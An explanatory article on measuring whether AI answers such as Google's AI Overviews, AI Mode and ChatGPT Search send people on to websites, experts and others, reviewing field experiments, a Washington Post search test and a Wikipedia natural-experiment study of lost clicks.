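# Measuring whether AI assistants send people to sources, experts and other people, or keep them

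## What is being measured, and in what units

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, and the AI-written summaries at the top of many search results pages, now answer questions that people used to take to a website, a professional or someone they knew. Economists, computer scientists, publishers and analytics firms are trying to measure whether people go on to one of those after getting an answer or stop there. They use different methods and report results in different units, which makes the results hard to compare.

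Suppose a runner asks an assistant why one knee swells after long runs, and the assistant lists some likely causes and suggests rest. The runner may rest for a fortnight and think no more about it, in which case the answer was enough. Or the runner may open the hospital web page linked in the answer, book a physiotherapist, ask a friend at the running club who had the same trouble last year, or do all three.

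An assistant can send someone to sources, experts or other people. Sources are pages and documents that the answer draws on or that offer more information. Experts are doctors, lawyers, therapists, helpline staff and others whose job is to judge individual cases. Other people are everyone else the runner might talk to, from family to strangers on a forum. Visiting, calling or talking to any of them counts as outward contact if the assistant's answer led to it.

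These categories can overlap. In *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, the Google vice president Budaraju (2026) announced that Google's AI answers now include quotations from online discussions, with a link to the full conversation. Someone who only reads the quotation stays on Google, while opening the thread counts as a referral, which is a visit to an outside website that began with a click in a search engine or assistant. A visitor who then posts a question and gets a reply has also reached other people, but click data only show that the thread was opened.

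### From a link on the screen to a source in use

Outward contact takes several steps. The assistant shows a link or makes a suggestion, the person follows it, and the person uses what they find. Each step has its own rate, and these rates can differ greatly.

In an invented example, an assistant gives 1,000 answers. It puts five links in each of 600 answers and none in the rest, so it displays 3,000 links. People open at least one link after 60 of the answers and, because some open two, they click 75 times in total. After 30 of the answers, they read a linked page and rely on it when deciding what to do.

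| Count | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 600 answers with a link | 1,000 answers | 60% |
| 60 answers that led to a visit | 600 answers with a link | 10% |
| 60 answers that led to a visit | 1,000 answers | 6% |
| 75 clicks | 3,000 links displayed | 2.5% |
| 30 answers whose source the person used | 60 answers that led to a visit | 50% |
| 30 answers whose source the person used | 1,000 answers | 3% |

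All six rates describe the same people doing the same things. The 60% measures citation, the display of a source whether or not anyone opens it. The 6% is the referral incidence, the share of searches or chat sessions (here, answers) that produce at least one referral. The 2.5% is a click-through rate, clicks divided by the number of times a link appeared. This rate can fall without any loss of visits. If the assistant displayed ten links instead of five and people clicked as before, it would fall to 1.25%.

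Google gives site owners a click-through rate of this kind in Search Console, its free reporting tool. Schwartz (2026), in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, quotes the definitions: an impression is one showing of a link to the owner's site in an AI feature, and the rate is clicks divided by impressions. Answers that contain no link to the site are not counted, so a site could have a high click-through rate but very few readers.

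Referral incidence also depends on the unit of activity. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, count ten questions to ChatGPT in one conversation as one session (unless more than an hour passes between page loads), but ten Google searches as ten queries. Each session or query counts at most once towards referral incidence, however many links the person opens. Those without a referral stay in the denominator, because otherwise the incidence would always be 100%.

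Use, the last step, is the hardest to observe. Google approximates it with the "quality click", a click after which the user does not quickly return to the results (*AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*). This is a reasonable proxy, but it misses some useful visits and counts some useless ones. A visitor may find a shop's opening hours in four seconds and leave satisfied, and a page can sit unread in a forgotten tab all afternoon.

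When an assistant refers people to experts or to others they know, even the first step they take afterwards is hard to observe. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 answers advise the user to see a professional. Anyone with the transcripts can count those answers, but a click log can't show who made an appointment or kept it, and a talk with a friend usually leaves no record. Researchers have to ask users what they did or follow them over time.

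### What the products display

*Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) describes an AI Overview as a generated answer above the search results that lists the web pages it drew on. According to Google's guide for website owners, the system retrieves pages from Google's ordinary search index and often runs several related searches at once. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, it might also search for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. It then writes a response with links to pages that support it.

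Google keeps changing how those links look. In May 2026, Budaraju announced changes that put more links beside the relevant sentence and added suggestions for further reading at the end of many answers. On desktop, hovering over a link now shows a small preview of the website. These changes make sources more visible, which is the first step of the chain, but people may not open more of them.

Google's AI Overviews appear above the ordinary search results, so a user can reach a site from a link inside the summary or from one below it. Some studies count only one of these, and a figure for "clicks" is hard to interpret unless the researcher specifies which. AI Mode, Google's conversational search, has the same kinds of links as an AI Overview, but its answer replaces the ordinary results page.

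ChatGPT Search, which OpenAI introduced in October 2024, lets ChatGPT retrieve web pages while it composes an answer. It displays citations in the answer and further sources under a "More" heading. Shi and colleagues point out that ChatGPT retrieves pages in only some sessions. In the others, it answers from what the model learned in training, and there may be no source to click.

### How often AI Overviews appear

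The Pew Research Center found an AI summary on 18% of the Google searches its panel made in March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. Researchers who ran a field experiment in early 2026 put the share at about 42%. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, found AI Overviews on 43% of US searches in July 2026, up from 15% a year earlier, according to figures Liu cites. The analytics firm Semrush put the figure at 48% at about the same time, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026).

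AI Overviews have become more common, but it is safest to track their growth within a single data series. Pew's figure for March 2025 was 18%, and Similarweb's for that summer was 15%. The drop is more likely to reflect differences in the searches the two organisations observed than a decline in AI Overviews.

The share of queries that bring up an AI Overview depends heavily on which queries are sampled. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries through Google in March and April 2026 and got an AI Overview on 13.7% of them, about a third of the share in the experiment of the same year. The form of the query explains much of the gap. Queries phrased as questions brought up an AI Overview 64.7% of the time, and other queries 9.5%. Those rates imply that only about one trending query in thirteen was a question. Semrush's *AI Overviews have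 nearly doubled across five commercial search modifiers* reports 88%, up from 46%, for a list of commercial keywords such as searches for reviews and prices. That figure is a share of the phrases on the list, not of the searches people make, so a phrase that a million people type may count no more than one that a hundred people type.

The effect of AI Overviews on total clicks depends on how often they appear. If an AI Overview halved the clicks on every search where it appeared, and those searches had previously produced as many clicks as any others, total clicks would fall by 9% at Pew's prevalence and by more than 21% at Similarweb's. AI Mode is still much rarer, accounting for 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's data for October 2026, according to Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*.

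### How a website learns where a visitor came from

When someone clicks a link, the browser requests the page from the new website and normally includes the address of the site the person is leaving. This part of the request is called the referrer header (misspelled "Referer" in the technical standard). The new website's analytics software uses it to credit the visit to Google, ChatGPT or another source.

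The referrer header is often missing. A page's designer can mark a link "noreferrer", which tells the browser to omit the header. According to andreiabenites in *How is Google AI Mode traffic attributed in Adobe Analytics*, Google marks AI Mode's links this way. Phone apps also lose the header when they pass a link to the phone's browser. Analytics software then typically records the visit as "direct", the same category it uses for people who typed the address.

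The other method is to tag the link. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* page explains that ChatGPT adds "utm_source=chatgpt.com" to the addresses it links to, so that websites can recognise the visits. Until June 2025, ChatGPT tagged its citations but not the sources under "More", and visits from those sources appeared as direct traffic, according to PPC Land. OpenAI then extended the tags, which could raise recorded ChatGPT traffic even if users' behaviour stayed the same. One search consultant warned websites to expect a jump, as Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Updates To Improve Tracking In Analytics With More UTM Parameters* (2025) reported.

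SearchPilot's *How does AI traffic show up in analytics* (2026) lists which AI products passed a referrer to websites in mid-2026. It is compiled from trade sources and carries a warning to check the details before relying on them. According to its table, ChatGPT in a desktop browser passes the referrer, Claude in a desktop browser does so intermittently, and the phone apps of both pass none. Perplexity, an AI search engine, passes it most reliably. Most clicks from AI Mode arrive without a referrer. Clicks from an AI Overview carry the same referrer as clicks from an ordinary Google result, so the website's own software cannot distinguish them.

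Google can tell them apart because it sees the clicks, but it has released the numbers slowly. In June 2025 it began including AI Mode in Search Console's totals, but site owners could not separate it out, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Now Counting AI Mode Clicks, Impressions & Positions* (2025). A year later it started showing owners how often their pages appeared in its AI features. It did not add clicks until December 1, 2026, Schwartz reported, and it groups searches by theme because Google says that showing individual queries would breach users' privacy. Each owner sees only their own site's figures.

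### Searches that end without a click

In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009), the Google researchers Li, Huffman and Tokuda argued that a missing click often signals success, although search engineers had long treated it as a sign of failure. They coined the term "good abandonment" for cases where a user leaves the results page without clicking because the page has already met their need.

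To estimate how common this was, they sampled abandoned queries from a week of Google's logs in autumn 2008. They counted a query as abandoned if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours. (A zero-click search is defined more loosely, as one where the user opens no outside website, even if they then search again.) The researchers could not tell from the logs what each user had wanted, so they judged by hand whether an ideal results page could have answered the query outright. For the United States, they judged that it could or might have done so for 54.8% of abandoned queries on phones and 31.8% on PCs, and they offered these figures as upper bounds. They then checked the pages Google had returned and judged that the page clearly or possibly met the need in 70% of the answerable cases on phones and 56% on PCs, averaged over the United States, Japan and China.

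In their examples, someone who typed "1 USD in GBP" got the exchange rate on the results page. Someone who wanted the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport could have found it there too, but Google did not display it. They ruled out "how to ace an amazon phone interview" because a proper answer would be too long to reasonably fit on a results page. An AI Overview has room to attempt such an answer, so more searches can now end well without a click. But people who never open the source are less likely to notice a mistake in the summary, so more searches can also end badly without their knowing.

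Asking users gives firmer evidence than guessing from their queries. *Leaving So Soon?*, a later study, surveyed people about searches they had abandoned, some of them as they left. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one in five abandonments was unrelated to it.

Whether someone clicks therefore doesn't by itself show whether the search helped or harmed them, since people also click when the summary has left them confused. But without a click, the website loses the visit and any advertising income from it, even if the reader was satisfied.

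### What would have happened without the assistant

Google says its AI summaries complement websites, and in an August 2025 post on AI in Search it described total clicks from its search engine as "relatively stable". Publishers say the summaries replace websites. Xu and colleagues cite the music site Stereogum, which blames AI Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue.

A count of referrals cannot show whether an assistant increases or reduces visits to websites. In the invented example, 60 of 1,000 answers led to a visit. If the same people would have visited a website on 300 of those 1,000 occasions without the assistant, it has reduced visits by 240. If they would have done so on only 20, it has increased visits by 40. The log would be the same in both cases. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, makes this point about Search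 Console's new click reports, which cannot show how much traffic AI has displaced.

Each figure needs to be compared with what the person would have done without the assistant. If they would have made a visit or had a conversation that they now skip, the assistant has caused substitution. Shi and colleagues also describe the opposite effect, in which an answer reveals a useful source that the person would not have known to look for. They add that an assistant can replace a whole Google search, along with the visit that search would have produced, so a site may do well among ChatGPT's referrals and still have fewer visitors overall.

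The same question applies to experts and friends. Someone the assistant tells to see a doctor may have already planned to go, and someone who confides in a chatbot at midnight may have had nobody to call.

"Without the assistant" can mean the same Google page with the summary removed, a search engine in place of a chatbot, or no computer at all. The runner who didn't ask an assistant might have consulted the hospital's website, the physiotherapist or the friend from the club, or might have kept running on a swollen knee for another month.

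## Field experiments that hide or impose the AI answer

The best way to find out what people would do without an AI answer is to hide it from some of them at random. The groups should otherwise be much alike, so a large difference in their clicks probably comes from the AI answer. Google could run such a test on millions of users, but outside researchers don't have that access. In 2026 two teams published experiments that instead used browser extensions, small programs that can alter the Google page on the user's own computer. A third experiment tested AI answers in the search box of a newspaper's website.

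### An extension that removes the summary

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They accepted only people who used Google as their main search engine, Chrome as their only browser, and their desktop computer for more than surveys. They then used the extension to check each person's browsing history for the previous 20 days and excluded anyone with too little activity. PPC Land reported that 1,065 of the 3,710 people who began the screening entered the experiment. The researchers also dropped 19 people whose job was evaluating search results for Google, since they were unlikely to search like ordinary consumers.

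The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups for two weeks in January and February 2026. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For 374 others, the extension deleted any AI Overview before it became visible and moved the other results up to fill the gap. The extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched.

In a survey at the end, over 95% of both the control group and the group with hidden summaries said they had seen no change to Google or weren't sure. This matters because people who knew what was being tested might have clicked differently. The extension also recorded when Google tried to show a summary, even if the extension then hid it, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search with and without the summary.

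### Clicks with and without it

On the roughly 42% of searches that triggered an AI Overview, the control group made 0.38 clicks per search to outside websites, and the group with hidden summaries made 0.61. These counts include clicks on links in the summary and in ordinary results, but not on advertisements. Zero-click searches made up 72% of the affected searches in the control group and 54% in the group with hidden summaries. A search whose only click was on an advertisement counted as zero-click.

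These numbers come from the April 2026 draft. Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June, and its main figures are now a 39.8% fall in clicks and a 34.5% rise in zero-click searches.

| | April draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Searches by the two main groups | 70,132 | 68,089 |
| Share of searches with an AI Overview | 42% | 41% |
| Clicks per affected search, summary shown | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Clicks per affected search, summary hidden | 0.61 | 0.62 |
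| Fall in clicks due to the summary | 38% | 39.8% |
| Zero-click share, summary shown | 72% | 73% |
| Zero-click share, summary hidden | 54% | 54% |
| Rise in zero-click searches due to the summary | 33% | 34.5% |

The revision barely changed the main results. It mostly added analyses promised in the April draft, on types of query and on what people did after they clicked.

Searches that brought up no AI Overview served as a check. The extension had nothing to remove there, so the two groups should have behaved alike. Their click rates were similar, at 0.63 per search in the control group and 0.66 in the group with hidden summaries, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. If the people with hidden summaries had been more inclined to click in general, they would have clicked much more on these searches too.

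In Agarwal and Sen's control group, searches with a summary averaged 0.38 clicks and those without one averaged 0.63. That comparison alone is not enough to tell whether the summary or the type of question caused the difference. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which used ordinary browsing records, had the same problem. It found that users clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one, but it could not establish that the summaries caused the difference. When Agarwal and Sen's experiment removed the summaries, the searches that would have had one averaged 0.61 clicks, nearly as many as the rest. In their sample, then, the summary accounts for most of the gap, and the type of question explains little of it.

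People might click less per search but make just as many visits overall, because those who like the summaries might search more often. Control users made about 98 searches each over the two weeks, and users with hidden summaries made about five fewer, a difference well within the range of chance. But the margin of error runs from about 22 fewer searches to 12 more, so summaries could still be encouraging a fair amount of extra searching. Total clicks are a better guide to visits. On the affected searches, hiding the summaries added about 7.6 visits per person to the control group's 16, with a margin of error from roughly 4 to 12.

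### Where on the page the clicks go missing

More than four-fifths of the AI Overviews appeared at the very top of the page, and these accounted for the whole effect. People made 0.32 clicks per search when the summary was there and 0.60 when the extension removed it. When Google had placed the summary further down, they made 0.68 clicks with it and 0.69 without it. The loss was largest for the first ordinary result and shrank further down the page.

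Google, not the researchers, chose where the summaries appeared. People may click more when the summary is lower because of its position, in which case Google could restore the clicks by moving it down. Or Google may put summaries lower on searches where people want a particular website anyway. Agarwal and Sen point out that only an experiment that varies the position at random could separate the two explanations.

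The type of query probably also matters. According to PPC Land's report on the June revision, informational queries made up 71% of searches, and hiding the summary added 0.26 clicks per affected informational search. The researchers found no clear effect for navigational queries (to reach a known site) or transactional ones (to buy or do something), but they had far fewer of those searches and could have missed a modest effect.

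Some people may rely on the summaries more than others. Hiding them added 0.18 clicks per search among younger participants and 0.32 among those over 37, and it added more among people who had said they were comfortable with AI tools than among others. But the researchers compared participants in five such ways, and with that many comparisons, neither result is strong enough to rule out chance.

Links inside the summaries did little to make up for the loss. In an article on their findings, Agarwal and Sen write that these links received about 8% of all clicks. People therefore opened a cited source about ten times for every 100 summaries they saw if "all clicks" means every click the control group made, or about three times if it means only clicks on pages with a summary. The 8% in the browsing records is a different measure, the share of page visits in which people clicked an ordinary result.

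### A 40% fall, a 66% rise and a 15% loss

The 39.8% figure is the drop in clicks when summaries were shown, relative to searches without them. Because the extension removed summaries, the figure is easy to misreport as the rise in clicks without them, which was much larger. In the June figures, 100 affected searches produced 62 clicks without the summary and 37 with it. The difference of 25 clicks is about 40% of 62 but 68% of 37. Rounding in the averages slightly exaggerates the rise. Working back from 39.8% gives 66%, and the April averages give just over 60%.

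The result for summaries at the top of the page can be misread in the same way. Agarwal and Sen report that clicks increased by 88% when they removed those summaries, which corresponds to a fall of about 47%, not 88%, when Google shows them. The change in zero-click searches can be expressed in two ways because the original figure is itself a percentage. Their share rose from 54% to 73%, an increase of 19 percentage points, or about 35%.

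Based on the April figures, summaries reduce clicks across all Google searches by about 15%. The 40% and 66% don't apply to Google's traffic as a whole, because most searches in the experiment had no summary. Google shows a summary on 42 of every 100 searches, and each of those 42 loses about 0.23 clicks, for a total of nearly 10. In the group with hidden summaries, 100 searches produced 64 clicks, so a loss of nearly 10 is about 15%.

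A more direct comparison gives a higher figure than 15%. Across all searches, the control group made 0.52 clicks per search, 19% fewer than the 0.64 in the group with hidden summaries. But part of that gap comes from searches where neither group would have seen a summary. The extension can't have caused that part, so the 15% figure excludes it.

If summaries appeared on 48% of searches, as in Semrush's count, the same calculation would give a loss of about 17%, provided that the added summaries reduce clicks as much as the earlier ones. They might reduce clicks less if Google is extending them to searches for a particular shop or website. The loss also varies by site. A site that explains why knees swell may get most of its visitors from the questions that AI Overviews answer, and could lose much more than 15%, while a bank whose customers search for it by name might lose very few visitors.

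### Whether the lost visits were worth having

Google says the clicks people still make from its AI results are of higher quality, which would suggest that the summaries mainly eliminate low-value visits. Agarwal and Sen tested this in the June revision by measuring how often people used the back button to return to the results, how often a visit lasted less than ten seconds with no further activity, and how long people spent on the page. None of these measures differed meaningfully between the two groups.

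The reasoning is that the group with hidden summaries made the visits that the summaries would have prevented. These extra visits came to about 40% of its clicks on the affected searches. If a fifth of ordinary visits ended within ten seconds but half of the extra ones did, the share of very short visits would be 20% in the control group and 32% in the group with hidden summaries, a difference that would be hard to miss. The headline of Southern (2026), *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, is a fair summary of the finding on these measures. The measures are crude, however, because a short visit can still be useful and, as the researchers acknowledge, time on a page is hard to record accurately.

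They also asked participants how satisfied they were with Google, how good its information was and how easily they had found things. The two groups gave almost identical answers, averaging about 4 out of 5 on each question. Agarwal's explanation, given to Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, is that people use whatever is at the top of the page, so they read a summary and stop if there is one, and otherwise open a link and are just as content.

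Radsch (2026) uses the study to argue for regulation in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, and claims in a headline that AI Overviews "Give Users Nothing". That claim is stronger than the evidence. Agarwal and Sen found no *measurable* improvement, and Agarwal told Seufert that their survey could have missed small gains in convenience, because people answered it after two weeks and not as they searched. If each summary saved 20 seconds, the total over about 41 affected searches would be less than 14 minutes in two weeks, and few people would remember that when rating Google out of five. An economist might still count it as a benefit, particularly when added up across all of Google's users.

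The survey could detect a large change, since people sent to AI Mode gave much lower ratings. So the summaries probably didn't change people's experience of Google much, but they may have made it slightly better or worse. The survey also measured how good people thought the information was, not whether it was right.

### Making people use AI Mode

Agarwal and Sen treat their AI Mode group as exploratory because many of its members dropped out. Some uninstalled the extension. Others added a second extension that forced Google to show a plain page of links, and the researchers counted them as dropouts too.

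Those who stayed made 0.36 outside clicks per search, against 0.52 in the control group, and 70% of their searches were zero-click, against 60%. These figures cover all searches, with or without a summary, because AI Mode answers every one. Two flaws bias the comparison in opposite directions. The researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, however many questions it contained, which gives more clicks per search than counting each question separately. The people who quit may also have been those most eager to reach websites, which would leave a group that clicked less than the full group.

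Dropout biases the satisfaction scores in a more predictable way. PPC Land reported that the AI Mode users who stayed in the experiment rated their overall satisfaction 1.14 points lower than the control group on a five-point scale, and the quality of information 1.15 points lower. If the most annoyed people had already left, the full group would probably have given lower ratings.

*AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience* (Wang, Gleason, Bart, Wilson and Metaxa, August 2026) reports a second experiment on the same question, with new participants. Lazuk (2026) summarises it for search marketers in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*. The 1,100 participants used Google in their everyday browsing. The researchers removed both AI Overviews and AI Mode for some participants and made AI Mode the only option for others. The AI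 Mode-only condition lasted a week, according to Dobler (2026) in *Studie*.

Removing the AI features raised the click-through rate, the share of searches that lead to a click on an outside website, by 8.8 percentage points. Imposing AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points. Agarwal and Sen measure clicks per search, which can count several clicks from one search, but their zero-click figures allow a rough comparison. Half of all searches in their group with hidden summaries led to an outside click, against 40% in the control group, and this 10-point difference is close to the 8.8 points above. Liu compares the two trials on only the searches where an AI Overview appears and estimates the reduction in clicks at about 40% in both.

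In both trials, AI Mode reduced the share of searches that led to a click, by 10 percentage points in Agarwal and Sen's and by 18.8 in Wang and colleagues'. Some of the difference could be because Agarwal and Sen counted a conversation as one search. A fall of 18.8 points is much larger than a fall of 18.8%. If 40% of searches had led to a click beforehand, as in Agarwal and Sen's control group, an 18.8-point fall would mean that nearly half of those searches no longer did.

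People restricted to AI Mode clicked less on news sites, Reddit and Wikipedia. They spent longer on each search session but had fewer sessions. They also trusted the information less, were less satisfied, and felt less in control of their searches. Some complained that they saw too few sources or had trouble reaching a specific website. Their use of rival search engines (Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo) rose by 11.2 percentage points.

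Because of that last result, a measure limited to Google's own pages would overstate the harm to websites. A person who gives up on AI Mode and goes to Bing may open a website from there, in which case the site loses a referral from Google but not a reader. This was less of a concern when Agarwal and Sen hid the summaries, because few people noticed the change and both groups reported using other browsers and devices about equally often.

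The trials also imposed AI Mode on every search, whereas many of the people who ordinarily use it have presumably chosen it for questions that suit it. Participants had to use it even to find a login page. A consent form that appears to belong to Wang and colleagues' study, the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University's *Join the study*, warned volunteers that the extension might alter Google Search. Some participants may still have given low ratings because they were irritated at losing the ordinary page, and people who had months to get used to AI Mode might come to like it more. Both trials are better evidence of what would happen if Google made AI Mode compulsory tomorrow than of how it affects people who now choose it.

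### How far the results apply

Agarwal and Sen's participants accepted payment to let researchers record their browsing, even in private windows. Many people would refuse, and those who accept may be unusual in other ways. Random assignment keeps the comparison between the groups fair, but it doesn't make the participants representative of the public. The sample was also smaller than the roughly 1,500 people planned in the trial's registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). The shortfall matters little for a main effect this large, but it weakens comparisons between age groups or types of query.

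The experiment covered only desktop computers, so it can't establish the size of the effect on phones. The effect might well be larger there, because a summary at the top can fill a phone's screen and push every ordinary result out of sight. But Google's 2009 study of good abandonment found that people on phones more often want a quick fact, so they might click on few results even without a summary.

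The experiment lasted only two weeks, but there is some evidence that the effect lasts longer. Sen told Seufert that about 60% of participants kept the extension after their final payment. The researchers then swapped the groups, restoring summaries for people who had been without them and hiding them from the control group. Clicks again rose when the summaries disappeared. This makes it less likely that a lasting difference between the groups caused the original result, though the people who stayed on had chosen to do so.

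Sen thinks that over a longer period, clicks could partly recover if people learn to scroll past summaries they don't need, or fall further if Google makes its search page more like AI Mode. Since data collection ended in February 2026, Google has also added the more prominent links it announced in May, and Agarwal considers their effect an open question. He stresses that the experiment tested one design, and that an AI summary users had to click to unfold might reduce clicks to websites by much less.

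### When the links lead back to the same publisher

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomized test that *The Washington Post* ran on its ordinary readers, without recruiting or paying anyone. Between October 1 and November 7, 2024, the newspaper assigned 37,561 people to one of two versions of its site search when they first used it. One version listed articles in the usual way. The other put an AI answer above the same list, with links to up to five *Post* articles it drew on.

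The researchers classified what readers did right after each search. With the AI answer, the share of searches followed by a click on an ordinary result was 21 percentage points lower, while the share followed by a click on a cited article was 14 points higher. Follow-up searches without an article click rose by 11 points, and browsing elsewhere on the site fell by 5. In both groups, about 21% of searches ended the visit.

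Readers opened 18% fewer articles per search, as one would expect if the answers replaced some reading. But they also searched 29% more often, and each reader opened about 6% more articles overall, consistent with the product of the two changes (0.82 × 1.29 ≈ 1.06). The number of articles opened therefore fell when measured per search but rose when measured per reader.

The increase is good for the *Post*, but it is no reason to expect the same for websites that depend on Google. Every link in the test led to another page of the same newspaper, so none of the clicks was a referral. When a reader skipped an article and searched again, they stayed on the *Post*'s site, and the newspaper had another chance to interest them in its journalism. When someone skips a website's link on Google and searches again, they stay on Google, and their next click may go to a competitor. Lee and colleagues note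 this difference. Agarwal and Sen found no clear sign that AI Overviews lead people to search more, so there may be no extra searches to make up for the lost clicks.

People opened cited articles at the *Post* much more often than they opened cited sources in Google's summaries, perhaps because the *Post*'s readers had come to read the *Post*. Someone who asks Google for a boiling point has no such attachment to the page that supplied it. Reluctance to open sources may therefore not be a fixed habit of people who read AI answers.

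The random assignment was less clean than in the extension study. The *Post* ran the test itself and gave the researchers the records afterwards. The share of new entrants who got AI answers varied from day to day, and the groups' behaviour before the first search differed slightly, but by more than chance would readily explain. Adjusting for those differences and for the week of entry hardly changed the estimates, so neither is likely to account for effects of this size.

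The paper's finding that readers with AI answers consumed 82% more information needs more care, because the researchers counted an answer as consumed when it appeared on the screen, whether or not anyone read it. By the same method, the share of readers reached by the newspaper's most widely read topics rose from 36.9% to 55.4%, but it fell to 35.1% when the researchers counted only the articles that people opened.

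## Natural experiments on Wikipedia, question forums and sites free to opt out

Google introduced AI Overviews country by country. Every US user got them in May 2024, but Google didn't bring them to the European Union until March 2025. Economists call this a natural experiment, because events outside the researchers' control determined who got the feature and when. It lacks the random assignment of the browser-extension trials, but it covers millions of people who never volunteered for a study.

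### Wikipedia in English, German and French

In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) use the gap between launches to estimate how many visits Wikipedia lost. Their October 2026 revision follows about 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German, and slightly more that exist in both English and French. They compare each article's monthly visits from search engines in the five months before the US launch with those in the eight months from May to December 2024.

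The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has reported an 8% fall in human traffic over a year, according to Gulf News' *From clicks to chat*. It noticed the fall only after filtering out bots that had been counted as people. A before-and-after comparison like this can't separate the effect of AI Overviews from the effects of everything else that changed that year. Difference-in-differences tries to isolate one cause by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. Here, the German edition shows roughly what would have happened to the same articles without AI Overviews.

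| Search visits per article per month | Before | After | Change in visits | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −663 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −67 | −10.7% |

English articles averaged 3,559 visits after the launch, 5.6% fewer than the roughly 3,769 they would have averaged if they had lost 10.7% like the German ones. The study's statistical model, which uses the unrounded counts, estimates the fall at 5.45%. It predicts an article's visits by multiplying their usual level by a factor for the month and, for English articles after the launch, by a further factor e^β. The estimate of β is −0.0561, which makes e^β 0.9455. With French as the comparison, the estimated fall is 4.82%. The margins of error run from about 3% to 8% for the German comparison and from 2% to 7% for the French. The average of the two estimates implies about 100 million fewer search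 visits a month to English Wikipedia.

All this assumes that without AI Overviews, visits in English would have changed by the same percentage as visits in German or French. The researchers couldn't observe that directly, so they checked whether the languages had moved together beforehand. They found no steady drift between them in the five months before the launch, and no fall when they reran the analysis as if the launch had happened in March. The gap between languages still varied from month to month. The German result holds if each monthly change in the gap after the launch, apart from any effect of AI Overviews, was at most 40% as large as the biggest change before it. For the French result, the limit is 35%. The results could therefore survive small disturbances, but not a large event in one language. Germany hosted the European football championship in summer 2024 and France the Olympics,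 and if those events sent more people to German and French articles than to English ones, they would have made the English edition look worse.

Chatbots could also have affected the languages unequally. King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown but challenges remain warn researchers* reports that researchers found no fall in Wikipedia use after ChatGPT's launch, but that use grew more slowly in languages where ChatGPT was available than in those where it wasn't.

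### How 15% became 5%

An earlier version of the Wikipedia study, dated April 2026, estimated the loss at about 15%, the figure Xu and colleagues cite. The revision differs substantially from that version, which counted all page views, not only visits from search engines. The April version compared 52,262 English articles with versions in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, using data up to August 2024.

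However, most of the drop from 15% to 5% comes from a change in the calculation. The April version subtracted numbers of visits, while the October version compares percentages. In the table above, English articles lost 663 visits and German ones lost 67. The difference is 596 visits, or 14% of the English starting level, so the April method would have given nearly the original 15% with the new data.

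Measured in percentages, the estimated effect rose slightly between versions. In the April data, average daily page views fell 16.6% for English articles, from 1,458 to 1,216, and 13.5% for articles in the comparison languages, from about 153 to 133. English articles therefore lost about 3.6% relative to the comparison languages. The April version's robustness checks included a similar estimate of 3.5%.

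Subtraction makes sense only if English articles would otherwise have lost the same *number* of visits as the others. The average English article had almost seven times as many search visits as its German counterpart, so a seasonal dip that took 67 visits from the German article would probably take several hundred from the English one. In April, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan defended subtraction, arguing that advertising income depends on the number of visits and that a common alternative, taking logarithms, can mislead when the groups differ greatly in size. Both points are fair, but neither makes equal losses more plausible.

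The choice of comparison language still matters. In an appendix to the revision, the researchers compare English with Japanese articles up to July 2024, just before AI Overviews reached Japan. They find that search visits to the English articles fell by 16.5% relative to the Japanese ones, even in percentage terms. After the US launch, visits to the English articles fell by 15%, while visits to the Japanese ones rose by 1.5%.

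### Whether 5% is consistent with a 40% loss per search

The Wikipedia figure is an average over all search visits, including those from countries without AI Overviews and from searches that showed no summary. Agarwal and Sen's 39.8% is the loss on searches that did show one. To compare them, multiply the shares that stand between them. About 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States, and about 90% of searches take place on Google. If each summary reduced visits to Wikipedia by 40%, the overall loss would be

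0.40 × 0.90 × 0.40 × (share of searches with a summary) = 14.4% × (share of searches with a summary).

Summaries would have had to appear on about 38% of the searches to produce a loss of 5.45%, and on about 33% to produce a loss of 4.82%. They seem to have appeared much less often at the time. Pew and Similarweb found them on only 15% to 18% of searches in 2025, and the share in 2024 was probably no higher. If summaries appeared on 18% of searches, the expected loss would be only 2.6%, which is within the margin of error for the French comparison and just outside it for the German one.

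The loss could exceed 2.6% for ordinary reasons. Google extended AI Overviews to Britain, India and four other countries in August 2024 and to more than 100 countries in late October, so the US share understates how many English readers saw them. If the exposed share of readers averaged 55% over the eight months, summaries would need to appear on only 24% to 28% of searches to cause a loss of around 5%. Also, many people who end up on Wikipedia have a factual question, and Xu and colleagues found that summaries were far more common on queries phrased as questions. A loss that large therefore looks somewhat high but possible.

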